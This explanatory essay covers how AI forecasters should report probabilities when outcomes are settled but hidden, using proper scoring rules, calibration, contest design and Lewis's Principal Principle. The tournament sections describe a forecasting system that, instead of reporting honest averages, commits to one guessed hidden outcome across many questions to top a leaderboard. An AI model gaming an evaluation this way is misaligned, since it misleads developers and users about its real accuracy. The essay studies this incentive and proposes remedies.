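# What probability an AI forecaster should report when the outcome is partly settled but hidden

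## The question, and one example in numbers

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. Weather services, bookmakers and intelligence analysts have long produced such forecasts, and programs built on large language models now do too. Often, part of the answer already exists where the forecaster cannot look, such as in a sealed ballot box or a company's unpublished accounts. A single question can then have several defensible answers, depending on which facts the probability takes into account.

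Suppose a company has tested a rocket but published nothing about the test. It will launch the rocket next month whether the rocket passed or failed. Public evidence makes it 60% likely that the rocket passed. The launch has a 90% chance of success if the rocket passed and a 20% chance if it failed. What probability of a successful launch should a forecaster report?

One answer weights the two possibilities by how likely each is:

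0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

But nobody who knew the test result would say 0.62. An engineer at the company would say 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the result. Someone looking back afterward would say 1 or 0, because the rocket has either flown or it hasn't. If people can bet on the launch, the market price gives another probability, which may be near 0.62 or may have moved because someone at the company leaked information.

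| Possible report | If the rocket passed | If the rocket failed |
|---|---|---|
| Credence on the public evidence | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Chance given the test result | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Eventual outcome | 1 or 0, usually 1 | 1 or 0, usually 0 |
| Market price with no leak | about 0.62 | about 0.62 |
| Market price after a full leak | about 0.9 | about 0.2 |

An outsider has enough information to calculate only the 0.62. Getting the other numbers requires knowing the test result, seeing the launch or having a market to consult.

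### The terms

The *outcome* is what happens, written 1 if the launch succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The *evidence* is everything the forecaster may use to make the forecast. The *hidden state* is the set of already settled facts that bear on the outcome but that the forecaster cannot see. In this example, it is the test result.

A *credence* is a degree of belief. People can hold foolish credences, so this report uses the word to mean the credence that the evidence best supports, unless the context indicates otherwise. *Chance* is the objective probability of the outcome given the state of the world at a certain time, whatever anyone knows about it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a chance objective, but the rocket shows the practical difference. Publishing the test result would change the public's credence but would not affect the rocket, so the chance would stay the same.

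Chances are hard to observe because an event like a launch happens only once, but games are an exception. Forecasting researchers interviewed by Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* use Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game and continue it many times. The share of replays that end a certain way nearly measures the chance of that ending directly, given everything in the saved position. A forecaster who sees only part of the map could hold a quite different credence without being mistaken.

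The *market price* is the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and people often read it as the traders' collective probability of the event. Suppose the launch contract trades at 0.80 and the traders agree about the 0.9 and the 0.2. On that reading, the price implies a probability of about 86% that the rocket passed, compared with the 60% that the public evidence supports. Either some traders know something that isn't public or the price is mistaken, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

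A *label* is the number a developer compares a model's forecast with during training. Either outcomes or market prices can serve as labels. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes prediction markets as a widely used source of both training and evaluation data.

*Calibration* means that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Lee and colleagues explain that researchers measure it by sorting forecasts into narrow bins, perhaps five percentage points wide, and comparing the forecasts in each bin with how often the events happened. In 100 launches like this one, on average 60 rockets passed their tests, and 54 of those fly successfully. The other 40 failed their tests, and 8 of those fly successfully. A forecaster who says 0.62 every time is calibrated, because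 62 of the launches succeed. The engineer, who says 0.9 for the 60 rockets that passed and 0.2 for the 40 that failed, is calibrated too. So we can't use calibration to choose between credence and chance as a target. The outsider who assumes that every rocket passed and says 0.9 each time is not calibrated, because only 62% of those launches succeed.

### Ballots, a prize and a quarter's sales

Uncounted votes are probably the most familiar real case. In Alaska on 8 November 2026, five days after the election, the Democrat Mary Peltola led Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican, by 637 first-choice votes. Newsweek's *Ranked-choice twist* (2026) reported that 215,906 ballots had been counted and that the state held about 51,000 more that had not. Neither candidate had half the vote. If that held, officials would turn to voters' second choices on 18 November. Another candidate, also named Dan Sullivan,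 had 3,600 votes, and more of his voters had ranked Peltola next than had ranked the senator next.

All of this was evidence about the hidden state, which was the marks on those 51,000 ballots. No speech or advertisement could now change those marks. They didn't quite settle the result, because mail could still arrive and another 10,528 absentee ballots had gone out and not come back. Even so, the chance of a Peltola win was probably much closer to 0 or 1 than a careful outsider's credence could be. On 18 November, Alaska News' *Peltola flips Sullivan's Senate seat* (2026) called the race for Peltola.

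The uncounted ballots also delayed the scoring of forecasts. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at prediction. The day after the election, its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared their forecasts for 16 races with the prices on Polymarket, a betting site. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, on which lower is better. Because Alaska was still undecided, it had to give two results. The superforecasters scored 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101 if Peltola won, and 0.108 to 0.130 if Sullivan won. The forecasts dated from the day before the election, so only the Alaska outcome was needed to settle the scores.

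A prize that has been decided but not announced is a purer case, because almost nothing is left to happen. The Norwegian Nobel Committee reportedly chose the 2025 Peace Prize winner on a Monday and announced the choice that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025). No expert or news outlet had named the winner, Venezuelan opposition leader Maria Corina Machado, as a favourite, but her Polymarket price rose from 3.75% to nearly 73% overnight before the announcement, according to The Standard's *Nobel institute to probe possible leaks over peace prize*.

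If the reports about Monday are right, then on Thursday the chance of a Machado prize was very close to 1 while the price was below 0.04. That price was almost as far from the chance as it could be, though it may have been a sensible summary of the public evidence. Someone then seems to have learned the hidden outcome and bet on it. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspects Espionage in Nobel Peace Prize Winner Breach* (2025) reported three days after the announcement that Norwegian officials considered cyber espionage the most likely cause of the apparent leak, though their inquiry was still open. The price still never got near 1, perhaps because most traders could see only that someone was buying. It stood at around 70% just before the announcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Polymarket odds skyrocketed for Maria Corina Machado*.

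Events that are over but unreported are less dramatic and far more common. Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores forecasts, asked in its spring 2026 tournament how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. In early January, nearly all of those deliveries were still to come. By the middle of March most had been made, and by 1 April all of them had, but the public still had to wait for the company's report. Forecasts of company earnings are similar, because an estimate made shortly before a company reports is largely an attempt to infer what its accountants already have on file. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a system from the startup Samaya beat analysts' quarterly estimates 40 times out of 50.

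The field's usual vocabulary blurs the difference between when an outcome is determined and when people learn it. Lee and colleagues define a question's "resolution date" as the date on which its outcome is determined, but they also treat it as the date from which people know the outcome. The two dates coincide in their example, a question about a SpaceX flight that resolved "yes" on 14 March 2024. For the Nobel prize they were four days apart, and a forecaster working in that period was estimating an outcome that had already been determined.

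### AI forecasters and how good they are

An AI forecaster is a language model that searches for information, reasons about what it finds and gives a probability. The better ones run the model inside a larger program. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts from what remains, and another model reads their reasoning and sets the final probability.

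Simpler systems can be little more than a news search and a prompt. In the prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots for yes-or-no questions, the model reads the question, a news summary and a statement that the criteria for resolving the question "have not yet been satisfied". It writes down how much time remains until the outcome is known, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes". It ends its answer with "Probability: ZZ%". The prompt doesn't specify whether this is a credence or a chance. That omission is harmless for a rocket launch next month, because a model that can't see the test result can only report its credence. The statement about unsatisfied criteria is riskier when the event may already have happened unreported, because the model could take it as evidence that the event has not occurred.

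In late 2026 the best of these systems are about level with the best humans on the kinds of question that tournaments ask. Metaculus runs a regular contest, FutureEval, between bots and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap much too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The bots also vary widely in quality, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

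The other main benchmark is ForecastBench, which draws some of its questions from prediction markets and generates the rest from statistical series such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July 2026 that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cassi's system led, and the others included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. In an earlier piece, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had projected parity for November.

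The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison in 2024, and it accounts for the time since with a statistical adjustment that it acknowledges grows less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown, and it asks whether the top systems forecast independently at all. FutureEval is better evidence here because its professional forecasters answered the same questions as the bots in the same season, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

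Much of AI forecasters' strength lies in gathering evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes the company's agent reading Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's election board to answer a tournament question. Those results were public, but they were effectively hidden from any forecaster who never found the files or couldn't read them. What counts as evidence and what counts as hidden state therefore depends on who is forecasting, and a system that searches well will sometimes report a number closer to the chance simply because less is hidden from it.

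### What depends on the choice of target

The choice of target determines what counts as an error. Suppose a grader learns after the launch that the rocket had passed its test, and compares every forecast with 0.9. A forecaster who said 0.62 is off by 0.28, despite having made the best possible use of the public evidence, while one who simply assumed a pass and said 0.9 gets full marks. If the rocket had failed the test, the same grader would have marked the 0.9 forecast down by 0.7. Grading against the outcome of the launch doesn't require knowing the test result, but one launch is very little evidence of whether 0.62 was a good forecast. Finding that out takes a scoring rule and many questions.

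A developer training a model faces the same choice on a larger scale, because the model learns to imitate its labels. Outcome labels are 1s and 0s, and Lee and colleagues list their noise among the main difficulties of training forecasters. Price labels are smoother, but they reflect whatever the traders knew, including things the model could not have found out. In the Nobel case, a price label would have been about 0.04 on Thursday afternoon and about 0.7 on Friday morning, though no new public evidence explained the change.

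Suppose a satellite owner will put a satellite on the rocket only if the launch is at least 70% likely to succeed, and the forecast is 0.62. If the owner takes 0.62 for the chance of success, the rocket looks too unreliable, and the owner will turn down the launch. An owner who understands that 0.62 is a credence averaged over the possible results of a test already run would sensibly ask the company for the result before deciding. There is a 60% probability that the result is a pass, which would raise the probability of a successful launch to 0.9, well above the owner's threshold.

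## What scoring rules reward

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the rule that forecasters now call the Brier score. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his worry was that meteorologists found it easier to study the grading system than the weather, and so forecast something other than what they expected. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. For a yes-or-no question the modern version is

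(q − y)²

where q is the reported probability and y is the outcome. A forecaster who says 0.62 scores 0.144 if the launch succeeds and 0.384 if it fails. Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln q after a success and ln(1 − q) after a failure. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Log loss is the negative of this score, so a forecaster who reports 0.62 has a log loss of 0.48 if the launch succeeds and 0.97 if it fails. The log and Brier scores differ most on confident mistakes. A Brier score can't get worse than 1, but log loss has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens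 has an infinite loss.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets a better expected score by reporting their actual credence than by reporting anything else. If another report can tie but none can beat it, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The expected score is calculated from the forecaster's own credence, so even someone with a foolish credence expects to do best by reporting it, though they will still score badly over time.

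Plenty of reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Take the absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome. For someone whose credence is 0.62, its expected value is

0.62(1 − q) + 0.38q = 0.62 − 0.24q

which keeps falling as q rises, so the best report is 1. Accuracy, the share of forecasts that fall on the right side of 50%, has a different defect. On the rocket, reports of 0.51, 0.62 and 0.9 all have an expected accuracy of 62%, so a forecaster has no reason to choose among them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several papers on AI forecasting that report accuracy anyway, and they recommend it only as a sanity check.

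### Why the best report is 0.62

Let p be the credence that the evidence supports. The forecaster expects a Brier score of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster's report q does not affect the term p(1 − p). The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the best report is p, which is 0.62 for the rocket.

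It's natural to object that this ignores the hidden state. The test has already been run, the chance is already 0.9 or 0.2, and 0.62 is certain to be the wrong number. So put the test result in explicitly. If the chance is c, the same algebra gives an expected score of (q − c)² + c(1 − c). The outsider can't see the result and has to give the same q in both cases, so the overall expected score is

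0.6(q − 0.9)² + 0.4(q − 0.2)² + 0.6(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.4(0.2 × 0.8)

Only the first two terms depend on q. They are a weighted average of squared distances from 0.9 and 0.2, which is always smallest at the weighted mean of those points, again 0.62. A forecaster should therefore report 0.62 even when certain that the chance is not 0.62. More generally, Ziegel states in *Proper scoring rules* that a forecast should approximate the distribution of the outcome given the information available for the prediction.

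The longer calculation also shows where the outsider's expected score comes from. At q = 0.62 it splits in two:

0.236 = 0.118 irreducible + 0.118 reducible

The irreducible part is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.16, or about 0.118. This is also the expected score of the engineer, who knows the test result, because a rocket that passed can still fail on the day. The reducible part is 0.6 × 0.28² + 0.4 × 0.42², also about 0.118. It is the average squared distance between 0.62 and the chance given the test result, and the outsider could remove it only by learning that result. The two parts are nearly equal only because of the numbers in this example.

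Guessing that the rocket passed and reporting 0.9 leaves both parts of the expected Brier score unchanged and adds a third, (0.9 − 0.62)² = 0.078, which raises the total to 0.314. The guess looks even worse under log loss.

| Report | Expected Brier score if passed | Expected Brier score if failed | Overall Brier score | Overall log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, test result unknown | 0.168 | 0.336 | 0.236 | 0.66 |
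| 0.9, guessing a pass | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.314 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 or 0.2, test result known | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.40 |

If the rocket did pass, which happens 60% of the time, the guesser has the same expected score as the engineer and a much better one than the honest outsider. Guessing is a bad idea only because the guesser scores so badly in the other 40% of cases. A grader who looks at a single launch will usually miss this, because the guesser outscores the outsider whenever the launch succeeds, which is 62% of the time. If each launch depended on a separate test, it would take roughly 50 launches before the expected gap between the guesser's and outsider's scores was twice its standard error.

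None of this is peculiar to squared error. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described how to build proper scoring rules from convex functions, meaning curves that bend upward, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster with credence p, with higher scores now better. Someone with credence p who reports q instead expects

G(q) + (p − q)G′(q)

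where G′ is the slope of G. That is the height, at p, of the straight line that touches the curve at q. A line touching an upward-bending curve never rises above it, so the dishonest report can't beat G(p). For the Brier score with its sign reversed, G(p) is −p(1 − p).

The same curve shows why every proper rule rewards information. The engineer expects G(0.9) with probability 0.6 and G(0.2) with probability 0.4. Because the curve bends upward, the weighted average of these two values is at least G(0.62). The gap is the reducible part of the score. For the rocket, it is about 0.27 on log loss, which is the difference between the unrounded values of 0.66 and 0.40.

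Under every strictly proper rule, the true probability is the best report, but these rules can rank two wrong reports differently. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters who report 0.9 and 0.51. The quadratic rule, which is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, gives 0.51 the higher expected score, while the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper, gives it to 0.9. A ranking of imperfect forecasters therefore depends partly on which rule the organiser chooses.

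### Calibration isn't enough

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to take an average Brier score apart after the fact, using only forecasts and outcomes. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same number, and note how often the event happened in each group. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability forecast in each group and the frequency in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is large when the forecaster has separated likely cases from unlikely ones. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency, and is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

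Here is the decomposition for a long series of launches like the rocket's, each with its own hidden test. The last forecaster is an engineer who knows the test results but rounds every forecast to 0% or 100%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Always says 0.9 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.314 |
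| Engineer who says 0.9 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.118 |
| Engineer who says 1 or 0 | 0.022 | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.140 |

The outsider and the careful engineer are both calibrated, the outsider across all launches and the engineer within each test result, but they differ in resolution.

The engineer's resolution of 0.118 is the same quantity as the reducible part of the outsider's score. The overconfident engineer is measurably miscalibrated but still beats the perfectly calibrated outsider on the Brier score by a wide margin. Under log loss, however, the first passed rocket to blow up would ruin this engineer's score.

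Brier compared 85 probability forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the forecasters gave rain a probability of 0.8 or more, it rained half the time, and when they gave it less than 0.2, it rained 7% of the time. He advised them to adjust their scale. But he added that even good calibration wouldn't show how useful the forecasts were, since that also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

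Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, which for a yes-or-no question means how close it is to 0 or 1. A forecast of the historical average for the date is calibrated by construction but often not sharp at all. Calibration comes first because sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, so anyone can increase it by reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If the outsider moves from 0.62 to 0.9, the forecast becomes sharper but loses calibration. The outsider can make it sharper and keep it calibrated only by learning something about the test.

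Paleka and colleagues give an example in which calibration seems to favour the worse forecaster. A conclave of 100 cardinals is about to elect a pope, and there is one question about each cardinal. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. One of the 100 wins, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster, who knows something about the cardinals, gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the front-runners is elected, so this forecaster is worse calibrated, with a success rate of 20% in the 10% group and zero in the 0.5% group.

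The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors the discerning forecasts, averaging 0.0085 for them and 0.0099 for the uniform ones. The discerning forecaster's resolution of 0.0019 outweighs the calibration error of 0.0005. The example is also a little unfair to calibration; I think the problem is mostly with the sample.

All 100 questions depend on one election. If there were many conclaves and a front-runner won half of them, a tenth of the 10% forecasts would come true, and the calibration error would be close to zero.

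Murphy's third term makes scores hard to compare across different sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1 and appears better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same questions. Meteorologists often try to correct for difficulty by dividing the improvement over a simple reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Scores adjusted this way are generally no longer proper, although for the Brier score the incentive to misreport shrinks as the number of independent questions grows.

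### Small changes that break propriety

A platform can base its scoring on the Brier score and still reward dishonest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found such a case at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the life of a question, and a question closed early if the event happened.

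Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister resigns in the next two weeks, and that otherwise the minister will stay all year. If the resignation comes, those two weeks are the entire record. If it doesn't, they are two weeks out of 52. A high early forecast therefore counts in full when it is right and hardly counts when it is wrong. The report with the best expected score is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74

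from a forecaster who believes 10%. The squared error is still there, but its weight now depends on the outcome, and the proof above needs the weights to be the same either way.

Grading errors also change the best report, because a scoring rule rewards forecasts of the outcome the grader records, which is usually but not always what happened. If the grader records the wrong result for a random 5% of launches, the best report on the rocket is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.608. Such errors matter little for probabilities near the middle of the scale but a lot near 0 and 1, at least on log loss, where one wrongly graded question can ruin the score of a forecaster who was right to be almost certain. Paleka and colleagues work out the case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a 5% error rate, a forecaster who never goes below about 9% or above 91% scores better than one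 who always reports the true probability. That error rate is realistic, since earlier work by Paleka and others put it at 1% to 5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool.

### Contests that only the top scorer wins

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report gives the best expected score, but most forecasters compete for a prize, a title or a place on a leaderboard instead of being paid according to their scores. Witkowski and colleagues show how this changes the incentives, using an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event is 80% likely, and the second reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Reporting 95% therefore quadruples her chance of winning the prize, even though it worsens her expected Brier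 score.

Some contestants choose their forecasts to place well in the contest. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data-science site Kaggle, built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than to get each one right.

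In a tournament with only a few unrelated questions, forecasters have a real but fairly small incentive to distort their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others and the top three won prizes. When it reported honestly, the perfect forecaster placed in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much above the roughly 10% expected from luck alone. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These are the best results from a search over many possible distortions, so they probably overstate the gain a little. With about ten questions, the gain from distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared.

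That reassurance depends on the questions being unrelated. When one hidden state bears on all of them, adding questions makes honesty do worse. Paleka and colleagues show this with a hidden coin. Someone tosses a fair coin and conceals the result. If it landed heads, every later flip in the contest comes up heads with probability 2/3, and if it landed tails, with probability 1/3. Contestants must forecast each of the later flips before seeing any of them. The credence for each is 1/2, and an honest forecaster reports that throughout. Two others commit themselves, one saying 2/3 every time and the other 1/3. Their expected log scores per question, where closer to zero is better, are:

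| Forecaster | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always says 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Honest, always says 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but rarely finishes first. Whichever way the hidden coin landed, some contestant has bet on that result and will probably finish ahead. With ten flips, the honest forecaster comes first only if exactly five are heads, which happens about 14% of the time. With 100 flips, the figure is about 4%. Extra flips reveal more precisely how the hidden coin landed, but every contestant's rank still depends on that one result.

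Real forecasting questions often share a hidden state. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI system in September 2024 forecasting American politics and economics for 2025, including whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. An honest system estimates each probability under a Republican and a Democratic presidency and takes the weighted average, just as 0.62 is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.2. A system trying to top the benchmark has a better chance if it assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly. Good Judgment's comparison of superforecasters with Polymarket has a milder version of the same weakness. Its 16 Senate races fell on the same day, and a national swing that the polls had missed would have moved many of them together, so they amount to fewer than 16 separate tests.

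This can distort a leaderboard even if nobody intends it to. If a developer tests dozens of models that lean different ways on some hidden fact, the ones that happened to lean the right way will score highest, and the developer will overestimate how good they are. It is less clear whether current language models commit to a hidden state across many questions. Paleka and colleagues doubt that they do so reliably, because the models they had studied were not very consistent from one question to the next.

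### What organisers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. The forecast date has to change between periods, not just the month in which the questions resolve, so that the outcome of the 2024 election, for example, is hidden in only one of them.

Suppose a contest has four long periods, each with its own hidden coin. Someone who commits to a guess in every period gains about 0.057 per question on the honest forecaster when the guess is right and loses about 0.174 when it's wrong. Three right guesses don't quite make up for one wrong one, so the committed forecaster has to guess all four coins correctly to beat the honest forecaster, and the probability of that is 1 in 16. A single gambler will therefore probably fail, but if 16 gamblers cover every combination between them, one is bound to succeed. A contest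 with hundreds of entrants needs more periods, and these are scarce for backtests of new models because developers keep training models on more recent data.

Another approach is to change how the contest picks its winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their alternative is a lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organiser adjusts it according to how that forecaster's score compares with everyone else's average:

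chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n)(own score − average score of the others)

The score here is 1 minus the Brier score. A forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with this score, so the report that maximises the expected score also maximises the chance of winning, and the best strategy is again to report one's true probability. If the honest outsider and the 0.9 guesser enter this lottery for one launch, the outsider wins with probability 0.54, whereas in an ordinary contest the guesser would win with probability 0.62.

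When there are many questions, the organiser averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them and draws once. Honest reporting remains the best strategy even if all the outcomes depend on one hidden state. However, winning is only weak evidence of being the best forecaster, because no one's chance can exceed 2/n in a field of n forecasters. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster facing 99 hopeless ones wins at most 2% of the time.

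Witkowski and colleagues therefore offer a version that holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As questions accumulate, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) showed that the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters, rather than with its square, as in the earlier proof. But this version guarantees honesty only if learning about one question wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. The hidden coin violates that condition. After enough flips, whoever bet correctly on the coin will have won the most lotteries, so the honest forecaster is again at a disadvantage.

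*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) examines how much correlation between questions a forecasting contest can tolerate. It analyses a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning grows exponentially with total score, but slowly enough that no small group of questions can change it much. The lottery keeps forecasters approximately honest and selects a nearly best one, provided that each question is strongly correlated with only a limited number of others. Congressional races might meet this condition if the strong correlations were between races in the same state and the national swing was slight.

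Their formula requires about 387,000 questions to guarantee a 95% chance of picking, from 100 forecasters, one whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best, even if no question is strongly tied to any other. That margin of 0.1 is larger than the squared distance between the honest forecast of 0.62 and the guesser's 0.9, which is 0.078. By comparison, the breakdown of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues reproduce lists 6,402 questions. The formula covers the worst case, and an actual contest might need far fewer.

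No number of questions is enough to reliably identify the best forecaster when all the answers depend on a single hidden state. Witkowski and colleagues prove this using the extreme case, a contest whose questions are all copies of one another, so the first answer reveals the rest. Frongillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a variant of the hidden-coin example, in which the coin's probability is either 1/4 or 3/4. A forecaster who correctly reports 1/2 every time will always look worse than one of two rivals who report something else.

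## Chance when part of the world is already settled

In the hidden-coin contest, the chance of heads on every later flip was either 2/3 or 1/3 once the hidden coin landed, but the honest forecaster was right to say 1/2. The rocket case is similar, except that the chance changes more than once. Suppose nothing had decided the test result in advance, so the 0.6 was a chance as well as the public's credence.

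| Time | Chance of a successful launch | Credence of someone who sees none of this |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Between the test and the launch | 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.62 |
| After the launch | 1 or 0 | 0.62 |

The last row is less strange than it looks, because a sailor who lost radio contact before the test should still report a probability of 0.62 a week after the launch.

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis describes someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at first, falls to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, and climbs to 78% by 11:45. The walker arrives at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. Lewis writes, "What's past is no longer chancy." He adds that people who leave out the time usually mean the chance at the start of the process,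 so we might say even afterward that the walker had a 42% chance. If we leave out the time in the rocket example, "the chance of success" could mean the chance before the test or the chance at the countdown.

The assumption about the 0.6 matters because tests usually find faults that are already there. If the rocket had a cracked valve when it reached the test stand, its chance of passing was near 0 all along, and the 0.6 was only a credence. The 0.9 may also be only a credence, though a well-informed one. Perhaps one in ten of the rockets that pass has a flaw that the test can't detect, so each launch is already almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

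### The Principal Principle

Lewis starts with questions that he expects everyone to answer the same way. Suppose you are sure that a coin due to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads. Your credence, or degree of belief, that it will land heads should then be 50%. It should stay at 50% if you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses but somehow remain sure that the chance this time is 50%, because the record is evidence about the next toss only insofar as it is evidence about the chance. But if it is already afternoon and a reliable witness says the coin landed heads, your credence should be close to 100%, even though the chance just before noon was 50%.

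Lewis's Principal Principle covers all three cases:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C is a reasonable person's credence before any evidence comes in, and A is the event. X is the claim that the chance of A at time t is x, and E is any other evidence *admissible* at t. Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in A only through credence about A's chance. The 86 heads are admissible and the witness's report isn't. Lewis gives no full definition, but he counts facts about history up to t and facts about how chances depend on history as generally admissible. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, complained 25 years later that philosophers still didn't agree on what should count as admissible.

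Admissibility, like chance, is relative to a time. Someone who learns that the rocket passed should say 0.9, even if they know for certain that the chance before the test was 0.62. The test result is inadmissible relative to that earlier chance, but admissible relative to today's because it is now part of history. The same problem arises with leakage in a backtest, where a model that has seen a news report of the launch has no reason to match its forecast to the chance as it stood on the forecast date.

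The principle doesn't require anyone's credence to match the actual chance. Lewis calls that reading absurd, because it would mean that if a coin is fair, you believe to degree 50% that it will land heads whether or not you think it is fair. An outsider who says 0.62 about a rocket whose chance is 0.9 has not violated the principle.

What the principle does require is that credence equal the *expected* chance. Write X₁, X₂ and so on for the rival claims that the chance is x₁, x₂ and so on. Ordinary probability theory gives

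credence in A = credence in X₁ × credence in A given X₁ + credence in X₂ × credence in A given X₂ + …

By the Principal Principle, credence in A given X₁ is just x₁, and likewise for the others, so

credence in A = credence in X₁ × x₁ + credence in X₂ × x₂ + …

For the rocket this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. Lewis's example has three possible chances of heads, 50%, 35% and 80%, with credences of 27%, 22% and 51% respectively, and happens to give 62% as well.

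The sum is the same in every row of the table above. Before the test, the outsider is sure that the chance is 0.62. After the launch, the outsider gives credence 0.62 to a chance of 1 and 0.38 to a chance of 0. The expected value of the chance is still 0.62 even though the chance itself has changed, so someone who learns nothing has no reason to change their forecast.

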